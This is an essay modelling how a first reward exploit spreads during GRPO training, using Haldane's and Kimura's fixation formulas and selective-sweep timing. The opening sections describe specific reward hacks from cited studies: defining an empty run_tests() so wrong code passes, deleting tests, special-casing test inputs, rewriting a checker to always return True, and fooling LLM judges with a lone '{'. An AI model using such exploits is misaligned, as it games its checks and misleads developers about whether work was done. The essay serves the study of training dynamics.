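# Establishment probability and selective-sweep timing as models of how a first reward exploit spreads in training

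## Reward hacking, policy-gradient training and the spread of a rare gene variant

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in the reward signal without doing the intended task. It occurs in reinforcement learning, a part of a language model's training. The model produces answers, an automatic check scores them, and the trainer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the check only approximates what the developers want, training strengthens any behavior that passes it, whether or not the model did the intended task.

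In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied a coding exercise with this kind of flaw. Each prompt contains a programming problem and a remark that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but never shows the function. If the model defines its own run_tests() next to its solution, the loophole check runs that version, and a function that tests nothing lets any program pass. The reward is half a point for code that compiles plus three points for code that passes either the reference tests or the loophole check, so a wrong program with an empty test function earns the same 3.5 points as a correct one.

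An exploit is a specific behavior that earns reward through such a flaw. Coding tasks allow many exploits. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) mentions deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs and exiting early with a success status. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle with two editable files, one for the answer and one for the checking code. Some models rewrote the check so that it always returned True.

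The models in those runs were first fine-tuned on about 15,600 worked examples, roughly 1.2% of which cheated, and they almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, later peaked at hacking rates between 80 and 90%. But six of eight models that skipped the fine-tuning never took up the exploit. In EleutherAI's write-up *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the researchers told them to look for hacks.

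An exploit can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. In outline, this happens because the trainer can directly reinforce only what the model has produced. While the exploit is rare, most training steps contain no example of it, and nothing pushes its probability up. When an example appears and earns a reward, the exploit becomes a little more likely, which gives the trainer more examples to reinforce. Population geneticists have worked for about a century on a process that looks much the same, in which a useful gene variant spreads from a single copy.

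### One training step

The model in training is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. A rollout is one complete response, or one whole sequence of actions, sampled from that policy. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of rollouts that score above a baseline and lower the probability of those that score below it. The most relevant method here is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which takes its baseline from other rollouts for the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces GRPO to DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model from DeepSeek.

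Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a GRPO step into sampling, scoring, normalizing and updating. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples a group of rollouts for each, say eight. A checker scores every rollout, in the simplest case with 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Each reward then becomes an advantage, A:

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

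Finally, the trainer changes the model's weights θ. For one prompt x the change is

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x)

where G is the group size, η the learning rate and π(y_i | x) the probability of rollout y_i. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that makes a rollout more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights along it and a negative one moves them the other way. Every token of a rollout carries the same advantage, so the update strengthens an empty run_tests() and the wrong program around it together.

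Suppose the exploit is the only rollout in a group of eight that earns a reward. The group mean is 0.125, so the exploit lies 0.875 above it and each of the other seven lies 0.125 below. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by seven, is 0.354. The exploit's advantage is 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each of the others gets −0.35. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the general formula for a rewarded rollout in a group of eight as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the rewarded share of the group. Some papers, including *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), divide by eight instead of seven, which raises the lone success's advantage to 2.65.

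| Rewarded rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a rewarded rollout | Advantage of an unrewarded rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

The same exploit thus gets seven times as large an advantage in a group where everything else fails as in a group where six other rollouts succeed. The effect is large enough to matter in practice. Lyu and colleagues trained a model against LLM judges, which are language models that grade answers. In the first ten steps, the judges that were easy to fool accepted 19 to 23% of responses to hard problems, giving accepted responses a typical advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61 to 67% of responses to easy problems, for a typical advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. Exploits took off only on the hard problems, but the hard and easy problems also came from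 different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole reason.

A group of rollouts provides no learning signal when all eight fail or all eight succeed, because every reward then equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces such groups with newly sampled ones. Bay and Yearick call these groups silent and give their probability as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is here the chance that a single rollout succeeds and G is the number of rollouts in the group. At a success rate of 5% and eight rollouts, about two in three groups are silent. They estimate that 44% of groups are silent on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured success rates.

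When all rollouts for a prompt receive the same reward, they produce no update. An exploit therefore changes nothing on a problem that the model always solves honestly, because it earns the same reward as the other rollouts. On a problem where honest attempts always fail, the first accepted exploit receives the largest advantage possible in the group. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update for a given prompt is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of rewarded rollouts and G is the group size. This factor is 0.33 for one success in eight, against a maximum of 0.5 for an even split. A lone success therefore produces an update about two-thirds as large as four successes would, if the contrast between rewarded and unrewarded rollouts is equally sharp in both groups.

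GRPO also usually clips its updates. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction since sampling, the trainer stops pushing it further in that direction. The *DAPO* paper points out that with the common limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. Clipping therefore holds back rare behavior in particular, but only when the trainer makes several updates from one batch, since the first update starts from the sampling probabilities. To loosen this restriction, *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, and Lyu and colleagues trained with the same value.

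### The spread of a gene variant

Population genetics describes how common each gene variant is in a population and how that changes from one generation to the next. In a haploid population of fixed size N, each organism carries one copy of a given gene, so there are N copies in total. A mutation changes one of these copies into a new variant, which therefore starts at frequency 1/N.

What happens to the variant next depends on selection, which is systematic, and drift, which is random. Under selection, carriers of a beneficial variant leave more offspring on average than their rivals. Drift arises because each generation is a finite sample of the one before, and a carrier may die childless for reasons unrelated to the gene. A variant with only a few copies can therefore be lost however useful it is, and it stays lost until another mutation produces it again. A variant is fixed when every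 copy of the gene in the population is that variant.

Most new beneficial mutations are lost. In 1927, J. B. S. Haldane calculated the chance that one survives. A variant is established once it is common enough to be out of danger of loss. Selection then increases its frequency at a fairly predictable pace, and biologists call the rise from rare to nearly universal a selective sweep. Plotted against time, the variant's frequency stays near zero at first, then rises sharply and levels off near 100%.

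If the first rollout that contains an exploit behaves like the first copy of a mutant gene, the formulas of population genetics should give the chance that an early exploit becomes established, how long training usually runs before one does, and how long it then takes to spread through the policy's rollouts.

Part of the comparison is already well supported. Rad and colleagues show that, in an idealized model of GRPO, behaviors with an above-average advantage grow at the expense of the rest, following an equation closely related to the replicator equation of evolutionary theory. They explicitly compare GRPO to natural selection. They also find that a behavior with zero starting probability can never appear, so their model includes selection but has no equivalent of new mutation. It also leaves out drift because its equations track averages, which are a good guide to a behavior that fills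 a third of the batch but a poor guide to one that has appeared only once.

There are also reasons to doubt the comparison. Unlike a mutant gene copy, a rollout does not reproduce. The trainer uses it to update the weights slightly and then discards it, and the updated weights generate the next rollouts. Losing a behavior may also differ from losing a gene variant. A variant with no copies left is gone from the population, but a policy can keep a one-in-100,000 chance of some behavior through hundreds of steps in which no rollout displays it.

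### A run of 76,800 rollouts

The comparison uses the size of the training runs of Lyu and colleagues. Each step has 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, so the number of rollouts per step, B, is 256. A run lasts 300 steps and produces 76,800 rollouts. The starting probability, p0, is the chance that a rollout from the untrained policy shows the exploit. The example values of p0 are 0.001 and 0.00001.

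If training left the policy unchanged, p0 = 0.001 would produce about one exploit rollout every four steps and about 77 over the whole run. A first exploit would then be almost certain, and the main question would be what happens after it. With p0 = 0.00001, the expected number over the whole run would be 0.77, with about a 46% chance of no exploit at all.

Real starting rates can fall in this range. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from their untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found 19, about one in 9,200, that belonged to any of 14 known families of exploit, such as answering with a lone "{" or with the words "Thought process:". They then trained the model for the full 300 steps against a judge that was easy to fool. Five of the 76,800 training responses resembled exploits, and exploitation never spread. The judge may not have accepted all five, so this is weak evidence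 on how often a *rewarded* exploit disappears, but it does show that an exploit can appear without spreading. To get exploits to spread, the researchers had to raise p0 by planting examples in the fine-tuning data.

EleutherAI has proposed using the same comparison as a safety test. If the hack rate is many orders of magnitude too low for a hack to be expected among a run's completions, the run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. The lower of the two example values would fail this test, because its expected count of 0.77 is only slightly below one. EleutherAI also warns that rates this small are hard to measure, because a great many different strings of text can amount to the same hack.

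### Log-odds and onset

Log-odds are easier to work with than percentages for behavior this rare. If a rollout shows the exploit with probability p, the exploit's log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Rad and colleagues also describe their policy in log-odds, because a gradient step changes the log-odds directly and the probability changes as a result.

A probability of 0.00001 corresponds to log-odds of −11.5, and 0.001 to −6.9. Starting from 0.001, a gain of 2.3 in log-odds brings the exploit to 1%, a further 2.4 to 10%, and another 2.2 to 50%, where the log-odds are zero. These three gains are nearly equal, but the first adds less than one percentage point and the last adds forty. If an exploit's log-odds climb at a steady rate, a plot of its percentage will therefore look flat for a long time and then rise suddenly, even though nothing special happened when the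 rise began. Whether the log-odds do climb steadily depends on how often the policy samples the exploit.

Onset is the training step at which hacking passes a stated threshold, but researchers use very different thresholds. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack, and their count of hacks includes some correct programs that come with a sabotaged test function. Lyu and colleagues test the policy every ten steps on 200 outputs and count an output as a hack only if it is wrong and the judge accepts it. They place onset where an exploit's share has risen five percentage points above its starting level and is still that high at the next test. For an exploit that starts near zero, the two thresholds are 2.9 units of log-odds apart, nearly the distance between 0.1% and 2%, so the same run can easily have two onsets many steps apart.

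## The chance that a single beneficial mutation survives

In 1927, Haldane calculated that a new mutation with a small advantage s survives with a probability of about 2s, a rule of thumb that geneticists still use. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, credits R. A. Fisher with the first quantitative treatment of the problem, in 1922.

### Following one copy's descendants

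The usual setting is the Wright-Fisher model, a population of N gene copies in which each generation replaces the last all at once. Every copy in the new generation draws its parent at random from the old one, and it is 1 + s times as likely to draw any given carrier of the mutation as any given non-carrier. The selection coefficient s is thus the mutation's relative advantage per generation. While the mutation is rare, one carrier has N chances to become a parent, each with a probability close to (1 + s)/N, so it has 1 + s offspring on average. When N is large, the number of offspring almost exactly follows a Poisson distribution:

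P(k offspring) = exp(−(1 + s)) · (1 + s)^k / k!

With s = 0.01, a carrier has no offspring 36.4% of the time, one 36.8%, two 18.6% and more than two 8.2%. An ordinary copy, which has one offspring on average, has none 36.8% of the time. A 1% advantage barely reduces the chance of having no offspring, which is why most beneficial mutations disappear.

Haldane treated the carrier's descendants as a branching process, in which every copy reproduces independently of the others and with the same odds. Let u be the chance that the line started by one copy never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do. If there are k offspring, this happens with probability (1 − u)^k, because each offspring has the same prospects as the original copy had. Averaging over k gives

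1 − u = Σ P(k offspring) · (1 − u)^k

and, since the Poisson terms add up to an exponential,

1 − u = exp(−(1 + s)u)

The value u = 0 always satisfies this equation. When s is positive, there is exactly one other solution between 0 and 1, which is the survival probability. This is because the chance S that the line still exists starts at 1, and each generation replaces S with 1 − exp(−(1 + s)S). S keeps falling toward the positive solution but never drops below it. When s is zero or negative, there is no positive solution, and in an unlimited population the line is certain to die out eventually.

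For small s, u is also small, and the first terms of the exponential are enough:

1 − u ≈ 1 − (1 + s)u + (1 + s)²u²/2

If we subtract 1 − u from both sides and divide by u, we get s ≈ (1 + s)²u/2, so u ≈ 2s/(1 + s)², which is about 2s when s is small.

A carrier has on average (1 + s)u offspring whose lines survive, which is slightly more than u. This average counts a carrier with two such offspring twice, even though the carrier has founded only one surviving line. The term (1 + s)²u²/2 is the expected number of pairs of such offspring, and subtracting it removes the double counting.

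Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, carries the expansion further, to 2s − 8s²/3 + 28s³/9. The second term is negative, so the 2s rule is too high, and the error grows with s. Solving the full equation numerically gives these values:

| Selection coefficient s | Exact survival probability u | Approximation 2s | Excess of 2s over the exact value |
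|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0197 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0937 | 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.176 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.314 | 0.4 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 1 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.797 | 2 | 151% |

At s = 0.5 the rule gives a survival probability of 1, although about four in ten lines die out. At s = 1 it gives a probability of 2, which is impossible. Biologists can usually ignore this error, since Bürger describes even s = 0.2 as high for an advantageous mutant. The full equation is the right choice wherever s might be large.

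Most losses come early. With s = 0.1, 33% of lines end in the first generation, 66% by the fifth and 75% by the tenth, out of an eventual 82%. Bürger also derives an upper limit on how long it takes for the chance of having survived so far to fall within 10% of its final value. The limit is 23 generations for s = 0.1 and about 240 for s = 0.01. A mutation with a weaker advantage is therefore less likely to survive, and its fate stays uncertain for longer.

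### When a few parents have most of the offspring

The same argument works for other distributions of offspring numbers. The average number of offspring is still 1 + s, but the number of pairs to subtract depends on how unevenly the offspring fall among the parents. If σ² is the variance in offspring number and s is small, the expected number of pairs of offspring is about σ²/2, and the survival probability becomes

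u ≈ 2s/σ²

A Poisson distribution with a mean near one also has a variance near one, so the formula reduces to 2s.

The variance in offspring number can greatly affect the chance of survival. Suppose that a carrier has ten offspring with probability 0.11 and otherwise none, so 89% of lines end with their first member. The average is 1.1, so s is still 0.1, but the variance is 9.8. The approximate formula gives a survival probability of 0.020 and the exact equation gives 0.021, about an eighth of the Poisson value.

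Bürger gives a milder comparison for s = 0.1, using a family of distributions related to the geometric. A line survives with probability 0.333 when the variance is half the mean, 0.182 when it equals the mean, and 0.039 when it is five times the mean. The Poisson distribution with the same mean and variance as the middle case gives a slightly lower probability, 0.176, so the variance accounts for most, but not all, of the effect of the distribution's shape.

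A mutation's chance of survival also depends on how it helps its carrier. In *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time*, Cui and Yuan (2018) studied mutants that reproduce sooner instead of having more offspring at a time, such as bacteria with a shorter cell cycle. If an ordinary individual has two offspring on average before the population is cut back to its usual size, such a mutant survives with probability of about s/ln 2, or 1.44s. They credit this result to earlier work by Wahl and DeHaan. The 2s rule would overestimate these mutants' chances by about 39%, even though they grow at the same overall rate as mutants with more offspring.

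These results all concern a line that can grow without limit. Applying them to a finite population requires showing that the branching process describes the mutation well until it is either gone or common enough for its growth to be predictable. The argument for this was long heuristic, but *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proves it for a broad class of populations. Cannings models keep N constant, as the Wright-Fisher model does, but allow much more variation in offspring numbers. In the paper's version, every individual receives a random reproductive weight in each generation, and each member of the next generation has a parent that is drawn with probability proportional to its weight. Selection multiplies the weights of non-carriers by 1 − s. The distribution of weights must not have too heavy a tail, which keeps any one parent from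 supplying too much of the next generation by luck.

The theorem shows that if s shrinks in proportion to N^(−b) as the population size N grows, with b between 0 and 1/2, the probability that the mutation takes over the whole population approaches 2s/σ². Boenkost and colleagues call this range moderately strong selection. In a population of a million, N^(−1/2) is 0.1%, so the range covers advantages that are small but well above 0.1%. An earlier paper by the same group covers weaker selection, with b between 1/2 and 1, which in a population of that size means advantages between 0.0001% and 0.1%. The group only conjectures that the formula holds when b is exactly 1/2. Because the theorem describes a limit, it doesn't give the size of the error for a particular population size.

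### Kimura's formula for any starting frequency

Haldane's u is the chance that a mutation's line of descent never dies out in a population of unlimited size. In a finite population, the mutation can reach fixation, after which it can never be lost (*couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele*, 2013). Kimura's 1962 formula gives the probability of fixation from any starting frequency.

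Kimura treated the frequency x as changing continuously, which is called the diffusion approximation. In a haploid population, selection raises x by an average of sx(1 − x) per generation. Drift adds random change with a variance of x(1 − x)/N. Both are largest when the population is evenly split and are zero once one variant has taken over.

Let u(x) be the chance of fixation from frequency x. One generation of random change cannot alter this chance on average, because u(x) already allows for everything that may happen later. The effect of selection on u(x) and the effect of drift must therefore cancel:

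sx(1 − x) · u′(x) + [x(1 − x)/(2N)] · u″(x) = 0

The factor x(1 − x) drops out and leaves u″ = −2Ns · u′. The slope of u therefore falls off as exp(−2Nsx). Since u must be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, the solution is

u(x) = (1 − exp(−2Nsx)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns))

Kimura wrote the formula for diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene, so his version has 4N where the haploid one has 2N.

A new mutation starts at x = 1/N, so the numerator is 1 − exp(−2s), or about 2s when s is small. If Ns is large, the denominator is close to 1 and the formula reduces to Haldane's 2s. As s approaches zero, the numerator approaches 2s and the denominator approaches 2Ns, so the probability approaches 1/N. This is because, without selection, all N copies of the gene are equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population.

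Between these two cases, the chance of fixation depends on how s compares with 1/N. In a population of 1,000, a neutral mutation has a 0.1% chance of fixation, and one with s = 0.001 has a 0.23% chance, a little more than 2s. A mutation with s = −0.001 still has a 0.03% chance, so drift can spread a slightly harmful variant through an entire population. With s = −0.01, the chance falls to about four in 100 billion.

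Kimura's diffusion approximation is also inaccurate when selection is strong. For N = 1,000 and s = 0.1, Bürger gives the exact fixation probability in the Wright-Fisher model as 0.1761. Haldane's full branching-process equation matches this to four decimal places, while Kimura's formula gives 0.1813. Reducing the population to 100 only lowers the exact probability to 0.1758. The branching process is therefore more accurate for a single copy with a clear advantage, even though it assumes an infinite population. Kimura's formula is more useful when s is close to 1/N or when the variant starts with many copies.

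### How many copies make a line safe

The chance of survival rises quickly with the number of copies. If n copies reproduce independently, all their lines die out with probability (1 − u)^n, which is about exp(−2sn) for small s. Kimura's formula gives the same result when Ns is large, because substituting x = n/N makes the numerator 1 − exp(−2sn). The population size cancels, so for a given s, a variant's chance of survival depends on its number of copies rather than its share of the population.

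With s = 0.01, a single copy has a 2% chance of lasting. Ten copies have an 18% chance, 50 have 63%, 100 have 86% and 200 have 98%. A mutation is usually considered established once it reaches 1/s copies, here 100, although the boundary is not sharp. With s = 0.1, ten copies have almost the same chance of lasting as 100 copies do with s = 0.01. In a population of 10,000, 100 copies are a frequency of 1% and ten copies are 0.1%, so a mutation can be very likely to spread while it is still very rare.

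Selection begins to outweigh drift when a mutant line reaches about 1/s copies. In one generation, drift typically changes a count of n copies by about √n. Because random changes partly cancel, drift takes about n generations to change the count by n, which is enough to wipe the line out. Selection adds about sn copies per generation, or sn² over those n generations, which exceeds n once n is greater than 1/s. A line smaller than this can easily drift to zero before selection has much effect, but once it grows past that size it usually spreads.

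Boenkost and colleagues first prove that the line grows to slightly more than 1/s copies with a probability close to 2s/σ². They then show that it almost always reaches a fixed fraction of the population, and after that almost always takes over. The method stops working at b = 1/2 because the branching process is a reliable approximation only up to about √N copies. When s is below 1/√N, a line of √N copies is still smaller than 1/s, so drift still dominates when the approximation fails.

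*Loss and fixation of strongly favoured new variants* (Mavreas, Goßmann and Waxman, 2022) extends Haldane's analysis to selection of any strength and any initial number of copies of the mutation.

### Assumptions behind the formulas

Later work has relaxed many of these derivations' assumptions, and *The fixation probability of beneficial mutations* (Patwa and Wahl, 2008) reviews much of it. The assumptions that matter most for a comparison with training are that copies reproduce independently, that s stays constant, and that a variant with no copies is gone for good.

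Cui and Yuan note that independence holds only while the mutation is rare. Once carriers make up much of the population, they compete mainly with one another. This barely affects the survival formula, because in a large population the lineage has well over 1/s copies by then. A more serious problem arises when chance events, such as a harsh winter, affect all carriers at once. The formula (1 − u)^n then no longer applies, and having many copies gives much less protection against extinction. In training, all rollouts in a step come from the same weights, so their outcomes may well be linked in this way.

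Kimura analyzed shared luck by letting s vary at random from one generation to the next. If the variance of s, V_s, is very small, a single mutation's chance of survival falls only slightly, from 2s to 2s − V_s. Large fluctuations can reduce the chance much more. In one of Kimura's examples, the average s is a tenth of V_s, and a mutation that starts at a frequency of 1% has only about a 3% chance of taking over, even in a population so large that ordinary drift is negligible. With a constant advantage, the same mutation would be almost certain to spread.

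The advantage may also change in a predictable way. If s_t is the advantage in generation t and u_t is the survival probability of a copy present then, Haldane's equation becomes

1 − u_t = exp(−(1 + s_t) · u_(t+1))

*Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* uses an equation of this form for a gene whose relative advantage depends on the population's average fitness, which changes over time. For small advantages, Cui and Yuan replace the constant s with a weighted average of the advantages in each generation, where generation t has weight s̄(1 − s̄)^t and s̄ is the long-run mean advantage. With s̄ = 0.1, the first ten generations carry 65% of the weight. Early generations count most because a later advantage cannot help a line that has already died out. In GRPO, the advantage of a rewarded rollout shrinks as more of its group succeeds, so a constant s is at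 best an approximation.

A variant with no copies left can return only through a new mutation, whereas a policy that has stopped sampling an exploit may still sample it again. Ralph and Coop (2015) account for repeated mutation in *Convergent Evolution During Local Adaptation to Patchy Landscapes* by multiplying the survival probability by the number of new mutations per generation, which gives the rate at which surviving lineages arise.

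## The wait for a surviving mutation and the length of its sweep

A beneficial variant spreads in two stages. The population must first produce a copy whose descendants survive, and those descendants must then multiply until they make up most of the population. Chance almost entirely determines how long the wait for that copy lasts, but the growth takes about the same time whenever it starts.

### The wait

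Suppose that each of N gene copies mutates into the variant with probability μ per generation. The population then produces Nμ new mutants per generation on average. Each founds a surviving line with a probability of about 2s, so surviving lines start at a rate of 2Nμs per generation. If the mutants arise independently and stay too rare to affect one another, then

P(no surviving line by generation t) = exp(−2Nμst)

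This is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(2Nμs).

In a population of N = 1,000,000 with an advantage of s = 0.01 and a mutation rate of μ = 10⁻⁹, a new mutant appears about once every 1,000 generations. One in 50 leaves a lasting line of descendants, so the mean wait for a surviving mutation is 50,000 generations.

Individual waits vary widely, because the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. A tenth of such populations have a surviving line within about 5,300 generations and half within 34,700, but another tenth still have none after 115,000. The expected remaining wait also doesn't shrink with time. After 50,000 generations without a surviving line, it is still 50,000 generations, because the mutants that died out left no descendants.

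This formula assumes the Wright-Fisher model, which *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009) also uses. *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (Desai and Fisher) uses a model with more variable offspring numbers, which lowers the survival probability to about s and doubles the mean wait to 1/(Nμs). For organisms that divide in two, such as bacteria, Desai and Fisher cite a probability of 2.8s, which would shorten the wait in the example to about 36,000 generations.

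### The sweep

Once a surviving line is large enough for drift to be negligible, its growth is easy to calculate. In each generation, selection multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s. The variant's log-odds therefore rise by ln(1 + s), or about s, per generation. If the variant starts at frequency x₀, its frequency after t generations is

x(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − x₀)/x₀) · exp(−st))

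This is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted as a percentage and a straight line when plotted as log-odds. The variant reaches half the population when its log-odds reach zero, which takes

(1/s) · ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)

generations. Garcia, Feldman and Regoes (2016), in *Investigating the Consequences of Interference between Multiple CD8+ T Cell Escape Mutations*, use this formula for HIV mutations that hide infected cells from the immune system.

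For a single copy, x₀ is 1/N and the time to half is about (1/s) ln N, or 1,380 generations in the example. The curve is symmetric, so the rise from half to all but one copy takes just as long, and the whole sweep lasts about (2/s) ln N, or 2,760 generations. Some papers define fixation more loosely. *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes*, for example, calls a variant fixed at a frequency of 1 − δ, for a small δ. With δ = 1%, the same sweep would take 1,840 generations.

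Population size affects the wait much more than the sweep. In a population a thousand times larger, the wait for a surviving mutant would be a thousandth as long, but the mutant's rise to half the population would take only 690 generations longer.

### The head start of a surviving line

The figure of 1,380 generations is too high, because it assumes that a surviving line grows at the average rate from its first copy. On average, one copy does leave about e^(st) copies after t generations. But this average includes all the lines that have died out, which count as zero. Only a fraction 2s of lines survive, and these few lines hold all the copies, so their average size is

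e^(st) / (2s)

A line known to survive therefore looks as if it had started with 1/(2s) copies. Putting x₀ = 1/(2sN) into the formula for the time to reach half the population gives (1/s) ln(2sN). In the example, the line appears to start with 50 copies and reaches half in 990 generations instead of 1,380.

The line began with one copy and grew unusually fast while it was small. Most lines that grew more slowly have died out. Desai and Fisher calculate that, in their model with s = 0.01, lines that still exist after ten generations have about 12 copies on average, whereas the average over all lines, including extinct ones, is 1.1.

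| Frequency of the variant | Generations, growing at the average rate from one copy | Generations, with the head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 690 | 300 |
| 1% | 920 | 530 |
| 10% | 1,160 | 770 |
| 50% | 1,380 | 990 |
| 90% | 1,600 | 1,210 |
| 99% | 1,840 | 1,450 |

Surviving lines also differ by chance in how fast they grow early on. A few that grow unusually fast raise the average size, so a typical line lags somewhat behind the head-start formula. Desai and Fisher find that the delay averages 0.58/s generations and varies by about 1/s from line to line. If the same delay applies in the Wright-Fisher model, the average time to half in the example is about 1,050 generations, give or take about 100. The length of the rise is almost fixed compared with the wait, which can easily be 5,000 or 115,000 generations.

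### Long stasis and a sudden jump

In the example, the average wait is about 50 times as long as the rise to 50%. The variant's frequency would stay near zero for tens of thousands of generations and then climb from 1% to 99% in about 920 generations. If other beneficial mutations were available afterwards, the pattern would repeat, and the population's average fitness would rise in steps separated by long waits of uneven length.

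Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, prove that large populations with rare mutations behave this way. They compare the result to punctuated equilibrium, Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould's proposal that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. In their model, the quick changes are ordinary selective sweeps, which look sudden because the waits between them are so long. The sweeps need no special cause, such as an unusually large mutation or a change in the environment.

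The flat part of such a plot covers two different situations. During the wait, the population usually has no copies of the variant, and the few that appear soon die out. Once a surviving line has begun, the variant still takes about 530 generations to reach 1%, but its log-odds climb steadily during that time and it is on course to take over. The two situations are hard to tell apart from the percentages alone. Comparing many identical populations would help, because the waits would differ by tens of thousands of generations and the rises by only a few hundred.

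### When the wait is no longer than the sweep

The wait and the sweep are separate only if a sweep usually finishes before the next surviving mutant appears. Dividing the time to half, without the head start, by the mean wait gives

((1/s) · ln N) / (1/(2Nμs)) = 2Nμ ln N

The selection coefficient cancels, because a weaker advantage lengthens the wait and the sweep in the same proportion. Whether sweeps overlap therefore depends mainly on how many mutants the population produces. Ignoring the factor of 2, they stay apart when

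Nμ ln N ≪ 1

Park and colleagues call this the periodic selection regime. Desai and Fisher use ln(Ns) instead of ln N to account for the head start, which makes the condition slightly easier to meet.

In the example, Nμ ln N is 0.014, so the sweeps are well separated. The table keeps N and s fixed and raises the mutation rate. Its last column multiplies the rate of new surviving lines by the 990 generations of the rise, so it only roughly estimates how many more lines start during a sweep.

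| Mutation rate μ | Mean wait (generations) | Nμ ln N | Further surviving lines during the rise to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 50,000 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 500 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 50 | 14 | 20 |

The change occurs at about the same point in simulations. Park and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 to 10 million with a beneficial mutation rate of 10⁻⁶ and advantages drawn at random around a mean of 0.02. Sweeps began to overlap visibly in the population of 100,000, where Nμ ln N is about 1.15. This value can be far higher in real populations. The lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) put 2Nμ ln N at about 2,000 for Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with bacteria, in which sequencing has revealed massive competition between beneficial mutations.

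Researchers disagree somewhat about how strict the condition must be. Bakhtin and colleagues require (Nμ ln N)/s to be small, which makes it unlikely that *any* new beneficial mutant appears during a sweep. The example fails this test, with a value of 1.4. About three new mutants would appear during a full sweep of 2,760 generations, although each would have at most a 2% chance of founding a lasting line.

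Extra mutants of this kind don't matter much. Udomchatpitak and Schweinsberg (2024), in *The Accumulation of Beneficial Mutations and Convergence to a Poisson Process*, study a population with an unlimited supply of equally beneficial mutations. They prove that, as N grows, the waits between sweeps become exponential whenever μ is much smaller than 1/(N ln N), the weaker condition. This holds even when many mutants arise during each sweep, because those mutants die out before they become numerous. The proof requires s to be small but well above 1/N, so that selection can overcome drift.

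### Variants that are already present

A population may not have to wait for a mutation if some copies of the variant already exist when conditions change and make it useful. Geneticists call this standing variation. The variant then reaches half the population in (1/s) ln((1 − x₀)/x₀) generations, where x₀ is its frequency at the moment of the change. If 1,000 of the million copies in the example already carried the variant, it would be almost certain to spread and would reach half the population in 690 generations. A population starting with no copies would need about 51,000 on average, nearly all of them spent waiting for a surviving mutation.

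Hermisson and Pennings calculated in *Soft sweeps* (2005) that standing variation greatly raises the chance of fixation for variants with a weak advantage. With s = 0.01, for example, 50 copies are about 32 times as likely to survive as a single new mutant. With s = 0.5, a single mutant already survives more than half the time, so extra copies could not even double its chance.

A language model's policy before training may resemble a population with standing variation because it already gives the exploit some probability, although that probability is not a stock of copies.

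### Repeated origins of the same variant

When mutations are frequent, several surviving lines of the same variant can grow at once. They all have the same advantage, so none displaces the others, and each ends up with a share of the population. This is one form of soft sweep, and the other starts from standing variation. A hard sweep starts from a single copy. Messer and Petrov (2013), in *Population genomics of rapid adaptation by soft selective sweeps*, argue that soft sweeps should be common wherever organisms adapt rapidly, as pests do to pesticides and bacteria to antibiotics.

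With an even larger supply of mutants, chance averages out and the random wait disappears. While the variant is rare, mutation adds μ to its frequency in each generation and selection adds sx:

dx/dt = μ + sx

If the variant is absent at first and never mutates back, the solution is

x(t) = (μ/s) · (e^(st) − 1)

The variant soon grows as if it had started at a frequency of μ/s, so it reaches half the population in about (1/s) ln(s/μ) generations. With s = 0.01 and μ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 920 generations, whatever the population size. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* (Stephan, 2021) likewise finds that the ratio of μ to s determines when soft sweeps with several origins occur.

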